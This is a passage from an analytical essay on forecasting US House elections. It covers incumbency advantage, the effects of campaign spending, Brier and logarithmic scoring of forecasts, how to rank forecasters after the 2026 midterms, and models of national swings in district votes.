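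Lee's method applies only to seats that were recently close. These are the right seats to study for forecasting competitive races, though the restriction is a limitation for most other purposes. A bigger problem is that the data stop in 1998.

### From 2 points to 10 and back

Ebanks and colleagues, whose data end in 2020, find that the incumbency advantage by the Gelman–King definition was about 2 points of vote share in the 1950s, rose smoothly to about 10 in the late 1980s, and has since fallen back to about 2. FairVote, which measures how far incumbents beat the result expected from their district's partisanship, put the advantage at 1.1 points in 2024, the lowest it has recorded. Both recent figures are small, but they come from different measures, so the drop from 2 to 1.1 may not be a real decline.

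The fall makes sense because split-ticket voting has declined, and an incumbent can run ahead of their party's presidential candidate only by winning over ticket-splitters. Ebanks and colleagues found that in the 1980s, a party's presidential and House vote shares differed by as much as 15 points in the average district. That gap is now about 2.5 points.

This has reduced incumbency from one of the main facts in a forecast to a modest correction. In the district from the previous section, a Democrat could expect about 50.5% of the vote in a year like 2026 and had a 55% chance of winning. If a Republican incumbent with an advantage of 1.1 points is running, the Democrat's expected share falls to 49.4% and the chance of winning to about 44%. If the advantage were 10 points, the Democrat would expect about 40.5% and have about a 1% chance, assuming forecasting errors stayed the same size, which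 was not the case in the 1980s.

The correction still matters in an even race, where 1.1 points changed the chance of winning by 11 percentage points. But it is an average, and some members are much stronger or weaker than a typical incumbent.

Early evidence from 2026 also suggests that candidates mattered little. Bonica (2026), in *Parties Are Electable, Not Candidates*, compared each party's candidates for statewide office with its combined House vote in the same state. Across ten key states, the average gap was 1.3 points. In Florida, the Democrats ran a former Republican congressman for governor and a democratic socialist for the Senate, and the two finished 0.8 points apart. In Texas, Bonica estimates that running a strong Democratic Senate candidate against a scandal-hit Republican moved about 3% of voters.

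This is good evidence that voters in 2026 mostly chose between parties, but weaker evidence about House incumbents. Adding up all the House races in a state averages out differences between candidates, so the combined vote could closely match the statewide vote even if some members ran 5 points ahead of their party and others 5 points behind. A 3-point effect, which Bonica considers small, would also decide many competitive races. ABC News partly attributes the first Democratic win in Nevada's 2nd district to a weak opponent, whom the retiring Republican incumbent refused to endorse. Reporters can find explanations like this after any upset, though some may be right.

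### The risk of defeat

If incumbents had an advantage of 10 points in the 1980s and 2 points in the 1950s, they should have been much safer in the 1980s. Ebanks and colleagues found that they weren't. Using 14,710 House contests from 1954 to 2020, they estimated the probability that each winner would lose the next election if they ran in it, counting primary defeats as well as general-election ones. The average was 10.9%. It varied a great deal with the type of election and the member's party:

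| | Midterm | Presidential year |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the president's party | 20.7% | 6.6% |
| Member of the other party | 2.3% | 7.9% |

None of the four figures trended up or down over more than sixty years. The estimates come from a statistical model that allows for national swings and local upsets. The researchers checked the model on elections they had not used to fit it.

The proposed explanation is that results were also harder to predict in the years when incumbents had a large advantage. In a district where the model expected exactly 50%, the result had about a 65% chance of falling between 45% and 55% in the 1950s and again in the 2020s. In the decades between, that chance fell as low as 40%. Incumbents had a larger advantage in those years, but the vote could also move much further from the prediction.

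Some rough arithmetic shows how this works. If the errors follow a normal distribution, those two percentages correspond to standard deviations of about 5.3 and 9.5 points of vote share. (Ebanks and colleagues use a distribution with more extreme results, so these are only illustrations.) The incumbent's chance of losing is then:

| Party's expected share without the incumbent | Advantage of 2 points, standard deviation 5.3 | Advantage of 10 points, standard deviation 9.5 |
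|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 55% | 9% | 6% |
| 58% | 3% | 3% |
| 62% | 0.4% | 1% |

At 58%, the larger advantage and the larger uncertainty exactly offset each other, so the incumbent's risk of losing doesn't change. In safer districts the larger uncertainty has more effect, and incumbents were at slightly more risk in the 1980s. But in an even district the larger advantage still cuts the risk by more than half. The average risk can therefore stay constant while the risk changes in competitive districts, which are the ones a forecaster most needs to get right.

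The risk of losing also varied widely around these averages. Among members of the president's party in midterms, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles of risk was 63.6 percentage points, so at least a quarter of them must have been more likely to lose than to win. The average risk was only 20.7%, which means most of the others were in little danger. An individual's risk also changed unpredictably from one election to the next.

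A one-in-five risk of losing in some midterms seems to conflict with a 97% re-election rate, partly because of the choice of year. About 4% of the incumbents who ran in 2024 lost, including in primaries. That is below the model's average for presidential years, but there was very little national swing in 2024. A probability estimated before an election has to allow for a large swing, even though most years won't have one.

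In the 2026 midterms, 37 House incumbents from the Republican caucus lost in November and four more lost primaries, according to ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026). The Green Papers' *119th Congress (2025-2027)* lists 218 Republicans and one independent in the outgoing House, with 37 Republicans leaving voluntarily. About 182 therefore sought re-election, and about 22.5% of them lost, close to the 20.7% that Ebanks and colleagues found for earlier decades. Among Democrats, seven of about 190 lost primaries and none lost to a Republican, a loss rate of just under 4%, compared with an average of 2.3%. The opposition party's incumbents have long been safe in midterms, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Lessons from history*.

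One close match doesn't confirm the model, and there is reason to think its overall average is too high. Ebanks and colleagues estimate how many members would have lost if all of them had run again, including those who retired or died. They say the share of winners out of office after the next election for any reason was only about two points higher than their estimates, or around 13%. If, say, 6% of members left without facing the voters, then 7% lost, and about two-thirds of those who left would have had to be heading for defeat to reach the model's average of 10.9%. That seems like a lot. Endangered members retire more often, but others leave because they are old or want a different job. In 2026, 30 House members gave up their seats to run for another office.

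Even so, retirements are useful to a forecaster. Brookings' *House retirement wave signals deep institutional frustration* treated the number of departures before the 2026 midterms as one more sign of a hard year for incumbents. When a member in a marginal seat retires, the party loses the incumbency advantage, and the forecaster learns something about how the member rated their chances of reelection. How much the forecaster learns is hard to measure, because some members leave to run for governor rather than to avoid losing.

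The incumbents who ran again in 2026 could not rely on their past results either. Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, had won all four of his earlier elections by at least 9 points, but he lost by nearly 4. CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026) counted a little over 40 Democratic gains. Since 37 Republican incumbents lost, most of those gains must have come in seats where an incumbent was running.

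### Why money is hard to interpret

Candidates who spend more usually win, and a model that includes spending will predict better than one with no information about the race. This doesn't show that spending caused the win. Donors prefer candidates who have a chance, which makes spending look more effective than it is. Incumbents raise more when they are at risk of losing, so their spending looks useless or even harmful.

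Suppose one incumbent has a safe seat, spends $500,000 and gets 68% of the vote. Another faces a serious challenger, spends $4 million and gets 51%. From a simple regression on these two races, we would conclude that each extra million dollars lowers an incumbent's vote share by about 5 points, even though the second incumbent might have lost without the money.

Jacobson's *The effects of campaign spending in congressional elections* (1978) found roughly this pattern. The more challengers spent, the better they did, while incumbents' spending seemed to make little difference. If the results are taken at face value, a plausible explanation is that voters already know the incumbent, so a challenger has much more to gain from advertising. Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno argued in *Salvation for the Spendthrift Incumbent* (1988) that incumbents' spending helps them too, after accounting for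 the quality of the challenger and incumbents' tendency to spend more when threatened. Jacobson defended the original finding in 1990, and the dispute was never fully settled.

Steven Levitt tried to get around the problem in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994). Levitt looked at House races where the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' talents and the character of the district are much the same both times, so they drop out when one election is subtracted from the other:

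change in vote = a × (change in challenger's spending) + b × (change in incumbent's spending) + national conditions

Levitt estimated that challengers' spending had about a tenth of the effect earlier studies had found. He concluded that spending has an extremely small effect on results, no matter who spends the money.

Levitt's study of rematches is the least confounded of the classic studies, but rematches are unusual races. Challengers who lost badly rarely run again, and by the second race many voters know both names, so advertising may have less effect. The method also can't remove all bias. If a challenger raises more the second time because the incumbent has become unpopular, the change in money still reflects the change in prospects. That bias would make challengers' spending look more effective than it is, so it can't explain why Levitt's estimate was so small.

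In *Equilibria in Campaign Spending Games* (2000), Robert Erikson and Thomas Palfrey explain why the bias should be smaller in competitive races. An extra vote is most valuable when the race is even, so candidates have the strongest incentive to spend then. When the race is nearly even, a small change in the expected result barely changes that incentive, so a candidate expecting 49% and one expecting 51% will both spend as much as they can. Spending in these races no longer depends on the candidates' prospects, which makes a simple regression less misleading. The bias is much worse in safer seats, where spending rises steeply as the race tightens. Their comparison of House races supported this.

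*The Financial Incumbency Advantage* (Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall, 2014) compares parties that narrowly won a seat with parties that narrowly lost one, and finds that winning raises a party's share of donations in the next race by 20 to 25 percentage points. Fundraising data therefore partly repeats what a model already includes about incumbency. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) pools 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate is zero. But *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, 2022) finds that an edge in television advertising wins votes, and wins more of them in lower-profile contests than in presidential ones.

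These last two findings are hard to reconcile fully. The effect of money on House races is probably small on average and larger where voters know little about the candidates. Even an effect of about one percentage point would matter in a nearly tied race.

A forecaster doesn't need to settle this, because fundraising can improve a prediction even if the money doesn't win any votes. Donors only have to know something that can't be learned from the district's past votes, such as that a challenger is unusually good. In a race without polls, fundraising is one of the few public signals about the particular candidates. FiftyPlusOne counts only money from individual donors, which seems sensible because interest groups give heavily to incumbents to gain access to them, so their donations are a weaker sign of who will win.

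Campaign money can be a misleading signal, and it was for both parties in 2026. Two months before the vote, Republicans were counting on a "massive money advantage", according to Axios' *The math behind a Democratic wave — or a GOP upset* (2026). Earlier in the campaign, Washington Examiner's *Campaign finance data paint complicated picture for House Republicans as 2026 approaches* looked at 17 toss-up seats, 12 of them held by Republicans. All five Democratic incumbents had more cash than their best-funded challengers, and the Republican incumbents' average lead was slightly larger. In November no Democratic incumbent lost to a Republican, and 37 Republicans lost. Perhaps more would have lost without the money, but a forecaster who took the cash as a sign of Republican strength would have been wrong. ABC News reports that Democratic donors considered one redrawn Texas district a lost cause,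 but Leticia Gutierrez won it for their party.

### A physics model of campaign spending

A recent attempt to predict House winners from money borrows its mathematics from the physics of magnets. Korbel, Dahdoul and Thurner (2025), in *Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model*, treat each voter as a small magnet that can point toward either party. Two forces act on it. Voters tend to agree with their friends and family, and each voter also follows one party's campaign, which pulls harder the more that party spends. In a simplified notation, the result m solves

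m = p × tanh((m + h₁) / T) + (1 − p) × tanh((m − h₂) / T)

Here m ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 is a tie. The variable p is the share of voters who follow the first party's campaign, which the researchers set equal to that party's vote share at the previous election. The two parties spend h₁ and h₂, and the S-shaped function tanh keeps the result within bounds. The temperature T, a term borrowed from physics, represents how easily people change their minds.

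Because m appears on both sides, the equation can have more than one solution. If T is at least 1, it always has a single stable solution, and in an evenly divided district the bigger spender wins. If T is below 1 and neither side spends much, it can have two stable solutions, one for a win by each party. The district then stays with the party it started with. Korbel and colleagues interpret this as the incumbency effect. When there are two stable solutions, their model predicts that the incumbent will win even if the challenger spends somewhat more.

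They collected data on the 9,135 House races from 1980 to 2020 and kept the 6,357 that had only a Democrat and a Republican as serious candidates. They then chose the temperature and a critical level of spending to make the model pick as many winners as possible. The best values were 0.922 and $1.83 million in 2020 dollars. They also repeated the exercise for each decade, using only districts where the previous result was fairly even:

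| Period | Races | Winners predicted correctly | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | 581 | 83.5% | $759,000 |
| 1990–2000 | 743 | 83.2% | $908,000 |
| 2000–2010 | 515 | 84.9% | $1.50 million |
| 2010–2020 | 765 | 83.5% | $1.81 million |

The "fairly even" races are those where the previous result was between 40% and 60%, which includes districts that one party won by 20 points. Many were neither competitive beforehand nor close afterward, so getting 83% to 85% of the fairly even races right is less impressive than it would be if all of them were close.

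The researchers also tested the model on the same races they had used to fit it. This probably inflates the accuracy only slightly, since the model has just two adjustable numbers, but the figures measure how well it fits past races rather than how well it forecasts. The model is also hard to use for forecasting because it requires both campaigns' final spending totals, which aren't available until the race is over.

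They ran a more informative test by comparing the full model with the rule that the bigger spender wins, adjusted for how the district voted last time. The full model's advantage was statistically significant but, as they acknowledge, small, because incumbents usually outspend their challengers and so the two methods tend to pick the same winner. They did not report how accurate it would be to always pick the incumbent, or to go by the district's presidential vote. Without those comparisons, we can't tell from the model's accuracy whether spending improves on predictions from partisan lean and incumbency.

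Korbel and colleagues also tried a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method for sorting cases into two groups. It reached 94% in training but only 80% on the whole dataset, which they said might be due to overfitting. Its inputs also included whether the winner was an incumbent, which a forecaster can't know before the election. Anyone who had that input and knew who the incumbent was could name the winner without a model.

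The paper estimates that a challenger needs about $140,000 to overcome the incumbent's advantage even if the incumbent spends nothing, and it suggests that caps on spending may be necessary to limit polarization. Both conclusions assume that money causes the results, which the data can't establish. In evenly divided districts where the two sides spent nearly the same amount, 39% of races ended with a margin under 10 points when spending was below the critical level, compared with more than 70% when it was above. In the paper's model, heavy spending by both sides pushes the result toward a tie. A simpler explanation is that both parties put their money into races they already expect to be close.

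## Accuracy and information: what a correct call in a safe seat is worth

Even a much higher accuracy than the magnet model's is hard to judge without a simpler rule to compare it with. In 2024, 29 of the 435 House seats had no major-party challenger, according to the news site IVN (2025), and 256 had a margin of more than 20 points. Every forecaster could call those 29 seats correctly without any skill, and they alone added almost 7 percentage points to each forecaster's accuracy.

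### Scores for probabilities

Accuracy is the share of races in which the forecaster's favorite won. It treats a 51% favorite and a 99% favorite alike. In a review of its own forecasts, Split Ticket (2024) gives the example of a race in which one model gives the Republican a 51% chance, another gives the Democrat 98%, and the Democrat wins by 0.1 points. Only the second model's call counts as correct, though the first model described the race much better.

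In this one race, the cautious model gets a worse Brier score, (p − o)², than the confident model, 0.26 compared with 0.0004. The score is a reliable way to compare the models only over many races. If each model repeated its probability in 100 races that really were even, the cautious one would average about 0.25 and the confident one about 0.48.

This happens because of how the expected score splits up. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

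q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the same for every forecaster. The second is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is

L = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

and its unit is the bit. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives the winner 99% scores 0.01 bits, and one who gives the winner 1% scores 6.6 bits. The penalty for calling something impossible when it then happens is infinite, while the worst possible Brier score is 1.

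Entropy is the logarithmic score that a forecaster who knows the true chance should expect on average:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Entropy measures how uncertain the result is beforehand. An even race has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.88 bits when the favorite has a 70% chance of winning, 0.47 at 90%, and 0.08 at 99%. Learning who won an even race therefore provides about 12 times as much information as learning who won a race with a 99% favorite.

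In symbols, calibration means that P(o = 1 | forecast p) = p. A good forecast must be calibrated, but this is a weak requirement. A forecast that gave the Democrat a 49% chance in every district in 2024 would have been almost perfectly calibrated, since Democrats won 215 of the 435 seats, but it would not have distinguished any district from another.

### A House with 45 even races

Suppose 390 of the 435 seats have a 99% favorite and the other 45 are even. A forecaster who knows this and guesses in the even seats can expect an accuracy of

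(390 × 0.99 + 45 × 0.5) / 435 = 93.9%

Now suppose a much better model picks the winner in 70% of the 45 seats that were in real doubt. Overall accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points, to 96.0%.

Most of the entropy, by contrast, is in the even seats. The 390 safe seats have 390 × 0.081 = 31.5 bits between them, and the even seats have 45, for a total of 76.5. The even seats make up 10% of the House but account for 59% of the uncertainty.

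The table compares three forecasters, all well calibrated, who differ only in what they know about the 45 seats.

| Chance given to the favorite in the 45 seats | Expected accuracy | Average Brier score | Total uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in all of them | 93.9% | 0.035 | 76.5 bits |
| 70% in all of them | 96.0% | 0.031 | 71.2 bits |
| 90% in 23, 50% in 22 | 96.0% | 0.026 | 64.3 bits |

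The second and third forecasters are equally accurate, but the third has removed more than twice as much uncertainty. The third has strong evidence in half of the seats and admits to having none in the rest. Someone deciding where to campaign would much prefer the third forecast to the second, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

The 59% share depends heavily on the assumption that the favorite in each safe seat has a 99% chance of winning. If that chance were 97%, each safe seat would hold 0.19 bits of uncertainty, and the even seats' share of the total would fall to 37%. The 99% assumption seems closer to the truth in most years. FairVote's *Monopoly Politics 2024* (2023) reports that its high-confidence projections were more than 99% accurate in six of the previous seven elections.

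Safe seats can still separate a good forecaster from a bad one, at least by the logarithmic score, which gives some credit for knowing exactly how safe a seat is even when naming the winner is worth almost nothing. If the true chance is 99% in each of 390 seats and a forecaster says 97%, the expected loss totals 5.2 bits, almost as much as the second forecaster gained by getting 70% of the even seats right. The same error barely changes the Brier score.

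Adding up the bits assumes that the seats are independent. If all 45 even seats always went the same way, the first result would reveal the other 44, and the 45 results together would hold 1 bit instead of 45. Real seats are partly correlated, so their total falls between 1 and 45 bits.

### Where real forecasts went wrong

FairVote's 2024 record looks a lot like the example. Its formula, which uses no polls, got all 360 high-confidence seats right but missed nine of the 28 toss-ups. Its only other error was among the remaining 47 seats.

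Nineteen out of 28 is 68%, close to the better hit rate in the example. Coin flips would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the formula probably predicts toss-ups better than chance. But this is a single election, and the nearly tied national vote suited the formula.

Split Ticket's model used polls and made its final forecast just before the vote. It got 427 seats right, two more than FairVote's. All eight misses were in seats it had rated competitive throughout the campaign, and six were toss-ups on the eve of the election. Two extra seats are too few to show whether the polls helped.

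Two of Split Ticket's calls show that picking the right winner is a poor measure of a forecast's quality. In California's 45th district, the model predicted that the Republican Michelle Steel would win by less than a tenth of a point. She lost by two-tenths, which counts as a miss even though the forecast margin was within 0.3 points of the result. In Florida's 13th district, polls led the model to rate the race a toss-up. The result was not especially close, but the model must have favored the winner, because Split Ticket does not list the seat among its misses.

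In FiftyPlusOne's back-tested House forecasts for 2016 to 2024, toss-ups likewise account for about 67 of the roughly 75 misses. FiftyPlusOne reports a Brier score of 0.029 for these races, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Picking the same favorites and giving each a 96.2% chance would have scored 0.037, so most of the improvement over guessing comes from picking favorites in easy seats. The rest comes from knowing which favorites were more likely to lose, which is harder.

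The model was underconfident: over the whole campaign, candidates it gave a 75% chance of winning won about 82% of the time. FiftyPlusOne also concedes that modelers can adjust a model based partly on its back-test results, and that only future elections can prove its forecasting ability.

### Fairer comparisons

The simplest improvement is to grade forecasters on competitive races alone. In the example, the second forecaster has an accuracy of 70% and a Brier score of 0.21 in the 45 even seats, compared with 50% and 0.25 for guessing.

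Another is to measure skill relative to a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A skill of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means a perfect forecast. Skill depends heavily on the baseline. Measured with Brier scores across all 435 seats, the first forecaster in the table has a skill of 86% against a coin flip, and the second has 88%. Against the first forecaster, who knows only which seats are safe, the second has a skill of 12%, or 16% in the even seats alone.

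Morris suggests a baseline of this kind in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, calling it the "smarter pundit" model. It predicts that a state will vote as it did last time, with some random error. The equivalent for a House seat would convert the district's partisan lean into a chance of winning. The baseline should also include the national swing implied by generic-ballot polls. Otherwise, in a year like 2026, a model would get credit for predicting Democratic gains in dozens of districts when those predictions all reflected the same fact, that Democrats were ahead nationally.

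A small example from 2026 shows why a forecast's accuracy needs to be compared with that of other predictions. Call the Map's *Prediction game results* gives provisional scores for 54 people who predicted races for the House, the Senate and governor. The site's own forecast picked 442 of the 473 winners so far, or 93%, but 31 of the players scored higher on the game's measure, which also counts margins in close races. The leading player picked 453 winners and missed those margins by 4.4 points on average, compared with 6.2 for the site. The leader's score owes something to luck, since someone had to come first among 54 players, but luck doesn't explain why more than half of them beat the forecast.

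#### Choosing the races to grade

Grading a model on competitive races requires deciding which races are competitive, and choosing them by how close the results were biases the test. Suppose a model predicts a lead of 4 points and its typical error is 8 points, so the favorite has a 69% chance of winning. Among races like this that end within 10 points, the favorite wins only 63% of the time. Among those that end within 1 point, the favorite wins 52% of the time. The model's probabilities are correct, but the selection has removed the races that the favorite won easily.

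The distortion is worse for safe seats. A calibrated forecaster who gives 390 favorites a 99% chance each should expect about four upsets. If all four upsets are narrow and 20 of the other favorites also win narrowly, then the favorites won only 20 of the 24 close races, or 83%. A test limited to those races would make the forecaster look badly overconfident despite being calibrated.

The remedy is to choose the list of competitive seats before the vote. FairVote published its 2024 projections 21 months before the election, along with the margins that define safe, leaning and toss-up seats. It changes a projection only when an incumbent leaves or a state redraws its districts. It had 367 high-confidence seats at first and 360 in the final tally. Anyone could have used its list of toss-ups to test other forecasters.

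A list of toss-ups made before an election can identify races that will be close, though it misses many others. Nearly 98% of the House races that the Cook Political Report rated as toss-ups in 2022 ended within 10 points. In 2024, 68 House races had margins under 10 points, but FairVote had listed only 28 toss-ups.

The list should also come from someone other than the forecaster being graded. FiftyPlusOne defines a toss-up as a race where its own model gives the leader less than a 65% chance of winning. A model that gives probabilities closer to 50% will put more races in that category and make fewer errors outside it, even if it uses no more information about the races.

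The test would still depend on which handicapper's list was used. Morris (2026), in *The race raters are lowballing the Democrats*, counted 21 House toss-ups at the Cook Political Report in mid-September 2026, 22 at Sabato's Crystal Ball and 33 at Inside Elections. A list can also go out of date. In mid-September, Cook rated 206 seats as at least leaning Democratic. Winning those and all 21 toss-ups would have given Democrats 227 seats, but they won at least 259, so they must have won at least 32 seats that Cook then rated as at least leaning Republican.

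It would be better to use the last ratings before the vote and to include seats that lean toward one party. Morris reads "Lean" as about a 70% chance that the favored party wins, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty, nearly as much as the 1 bit in a toss-up. Leaving these seats out would discard many of the races where a good model could add information.

### Seats that decide control

A race can be very uncertain and still have little effect on which party controls the House. In 2024 Republicans won 220 seats to 215, so different results in three districts would have given Democrats the majority. In 2026 Democrats won at least 41 more seats than they needed, and no single race came close to deciding control.

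The 45-seat example can put numbers on this. Suppose each party is sure of 195 of the safe seats. A particular toss-up decides control if the other 44 split 22 to 22, and the chance of that is 12% if the seats are independent. If Democrats are sure of 215 safe seats instead, they need only three of the 45, and the chance that one particular toss-up decides control is practically zero. Each toss-up still holds 1 bit of uncertainty in both cases. (Shared error would make an exact split less likely in the first case and a decisive seat a little more likely in the second.)

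So someone who mainly cares about the majority should weight races by how likely they are to decide it. A local reporter or a donor to one candidate has no reason to do so. The same districts often matter for both purposes, but in a landslide year a model could predict the competitive races very well and add almost nothing to a forecast of which party wins control.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that a presidential forecaster can do better than a rival in the average state but worse at predicting the national winner, because a few large swing states matter far more to the result than states that are easy to call.

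### How long it takes to rank forecasters

The main argument of that paper is that there have been too few elections to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Grimmer and colleagues imagine a contest between a skilled forecaster and a pundit who flips a coin, with only the winner of each presidential election counting. They make assumptions that favor the forecaster, such as that skill never changes and that elections are independent. They then calculate how many elections it takes before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having the better record:

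| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight, the best-known forecasting site of the period, had picked three of the previous four winners, so the 75% row applies to it. Telling two good forecasters apart takes much longer. If the favorite's true chance is always 89%, a forecaster who says 89% needs 2,588 years to reliably outperform one who says 85%.

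House elections should provide evidence faster, since there are 435 of them every two years. Grimmer and colleagues show why the gain is smaller than it seems. If a forecaster has the same accuracy in N races in each of T elections, the variance of the measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

where σ² is the variance of a single call and ρ is the correlation between being right in one race and being right in another. Adding races shrinks only the first term. The second shrinks only with more elections.

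Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 0.1. The 45 even seats then provide as much evidence as about eight independent races, and even an unlimited number of seats would provide only as much as ten. A hit rate of 70% would be two standard errors above 50% after three House elections, or six years. Separating 70% from 65% in the same way would take about 40 elections, or 80 years. Comparing two forecasters on the same races would be somewhat quicker, because much of the luck would affect both. House results can therefore show fairly soon whether a model has any skill in competitive seats, but they can't be used to rank several good models within a useful time.

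Gelman, who works on *The Economist*'s forecasts, thinks the paper overstates its case. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, Gelman accepts the mathematics but again objects to ignoring vote margins. Gelman argues that a coin flip would have been a ridiculous forecast in 1984 or 1996, and that if we judge forecasts by margins, we don't need decades to see that a good one is better than a coin flip. Morris adds that a coin-flipper would get states like Wyoming and Connecticut wrong half the time.

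Grimmer and colleagues answered that a more sensible pundit, one who gets the obvious elections right, would take even longer to beat. This is a good answer if forecasts are judged only by who wins, but it doesn't address the extra evidence in the vote margins.

Knowing the margin as well as the winner adds the most evidence in safe seats. If a forecast's errors follow a normal distribution, the winner of an even race provides about 64% as much information as the margin about whether the forecast leans toward one party. In a seat with a 99% favorite, the figure is only 7%. A correct call there is almost worthless as a test of the forecast, but the margin is nearly as useful as in any other seat.

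In 2024, Split Ticket's model picked the right winners in New York, New Jersey and Florida, calls that Split Ticket acknowledged in its review were easy. But it missed several of the margins badly, especially in heavily Hispanic areas. Checking only the winners would have hidden this weakness, which could lead a forecaster to miscall competitive districts with many Hispanic voters.

Margins in safe seats are also limited evidence of how well a model predicts competitive races. Safe seats have quieter campaigns and often weak challengers, so a model could predict their margins well and still misjudge a hard-fought race. Errors in many seats also share a cause, so 390 margins provide much less evidence than 390 independent tests would. The best test of a model for competitive races is how accurately it predicts the margins in a list of such races chosen in advance, over several elections.

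The two sides mostly agree about ranking forecasts. Gelman accepts that accuracy alone is essentially no help in choosing between reasonable forecasts, because there are too few elections and the models and conditions keep changing. Results can still rule out bad models, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016. In the same discussion, the economist Rajiv Sethi proposes measuring a model's accuracy by the profit an imaginary trader would make using its probabilities to bet on a prediction market. Sethi suspects that a coin-flipper would lose a lot of money, but the trader's results depend on the same few elections.

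### The 2026 ranking

Two days after the 2026 midterms, Morris published a ranking of the final forecasts for control of the House. Morris built the top-ranked model, FiftyPlusOne.

| Forecaster or market | Chance of a Democratic House | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 |
| *The Economist* | 92–93% | 0.005 |
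| Split Ticket | 92–93% | 0.006 |
| VoteHub | 89% | 0.012 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 |

Democrats won, so the ranking lists the forecasters in order of their confidence in a Democratic win. Someone who had guessed 100% would have beaten them all. The last score is about 80 times the first, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence. The result was 0.98 / 0.84 = 1.17 times as likely under FiftyPlusOne's forecast as under Decision Desk HQ's. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favor FiftyPlusOne by 54% to 46%. If Republicans had kept the House, the same calculation would have favored Decision Desk HQ by 8 to 1.

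Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast of who would control the House beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from August 1 to Election Day. Those 95 results aren't independent, because every forecast was about the same event. Once Democrats won, a forecaster who had given them a higher chance than the market every day was bound to have beaten it every day.

The Senate provides a little more evidence. Silver Bulletin gave Democrats an 82% chance of winning it, FiftyPlusOne 79% and *The Economist* about 50%, and Democrats won that chamber too. But the national vote affected both results, so they count as less than two independent tests. Morris acknowledges that very small differences in modeling could have put any of these forecasters first.

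Results in individual races are a better basis for comparison. Across six measures of accuracy, Morris ranks FiftyPlusOne second overall, behind Silver Bulletin. But Morris also built one of the forecasts being graded, and the markets were slightly more accurate than FiftyPlusOne in House races for much of the summer. Even a neutral judge would have evidence from only one national swing. A forecaster who was slightly too favorable to Democrats everywhere could have done well in dozens of competitive seats in 2026 and would do badly in the same seats in a better year for Republicans.

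## National swings: how safe seats become competitive

Grading forecasters on competitive races requires identifying those races before the vote. In early September 2026, district-by-district analysts rated between 381 and 395 House seats as safe or likely for one party, leaving 40 to 54 in doubt, according to Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026). Democrats later won at least 19 seats that those analysts had rated Republican.

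One explanation is that districts' past votes had stopped being a good guide. Another is that past votes still indicated which seats would change hands first, but the analysts misjudged the size of the national swing. Knowing how much of the error in House predictions is local and how much is national helps us choose between these explanations.

### The standard model and its weak point

Political scientists have long predicted district votes with what they call a linear-normal model. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, set it out and propose a replacement. In simplified form, the standard model is

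v = Xβ + γ + e

where v is again the Democratic share of the two-party vote. X contains the facts in the Gelman–King regression (the previous vote, the party that holds the seat and whether its member is running), plus whether anyone is unopposed, whether the state was in the Confederacy, and whether the president's party is defending the seat in a midterm. β is the weight on each fact. γ is a lasting quirk of the district that these facts miss, such as Collin Peterson's personal following in Minnesota. Everything else goes into e, which follows a normal distribution.

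The problem is the error term e, which the model draws separately for each district. Under the model, if Republicans do unexpectedly badly in Ohio, they are no more likely to do so in Texas. Over 435 districts these errors should nearly cancel out, so the model's forecast of the national result will have very little uncertainty. Because e is normally distributed, the model also gives almost no probability to a huge surprise in a single district.

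### The alternative, term by term

Ebanks and colleagues first convert the vote share to log-odds, y = ln[v / (1 − v)]. This is 0 at 50%, about 0.41 at 60% and 2.2 at 90%, and it prevents the model from ever predicting a share below 0% or above 100%. Their model is then

y = Xβₜ + γᵢ + ηₜ + ωᵢₜ

where i is the district and t is the election.

The district effect γᵢ is much the same as before. It stays constant as long as the district keeps its boundaries, so if a Democrat did much better than expected there in 2012, the model predicts that some of that advantage will recur in 2014.

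The national swing ηₜ is a single number added to every district in a given election. It covers only the movement that the known facts don't already predict. Nobody knows its value beforehand, but past elections show how large it tends to be, and the model includes that uncertainty. In the paper's example, Republicans campaigned nationally in 1994 on their "Contract with America", and districts everywhere moved toward them by about the same amount. Because all districts share ηₜ, the results in any two of them have a positive covariance equal to the variance of ηₜ, whereas in the standard model the covariance is zero.

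The weights βₜ can vary from one election to the next, but only around a common average. The weight on the previous vote is usually between 0.6 and 0.8. The standard model estimates each election's weights from scratch, which discards information from earlier elections.

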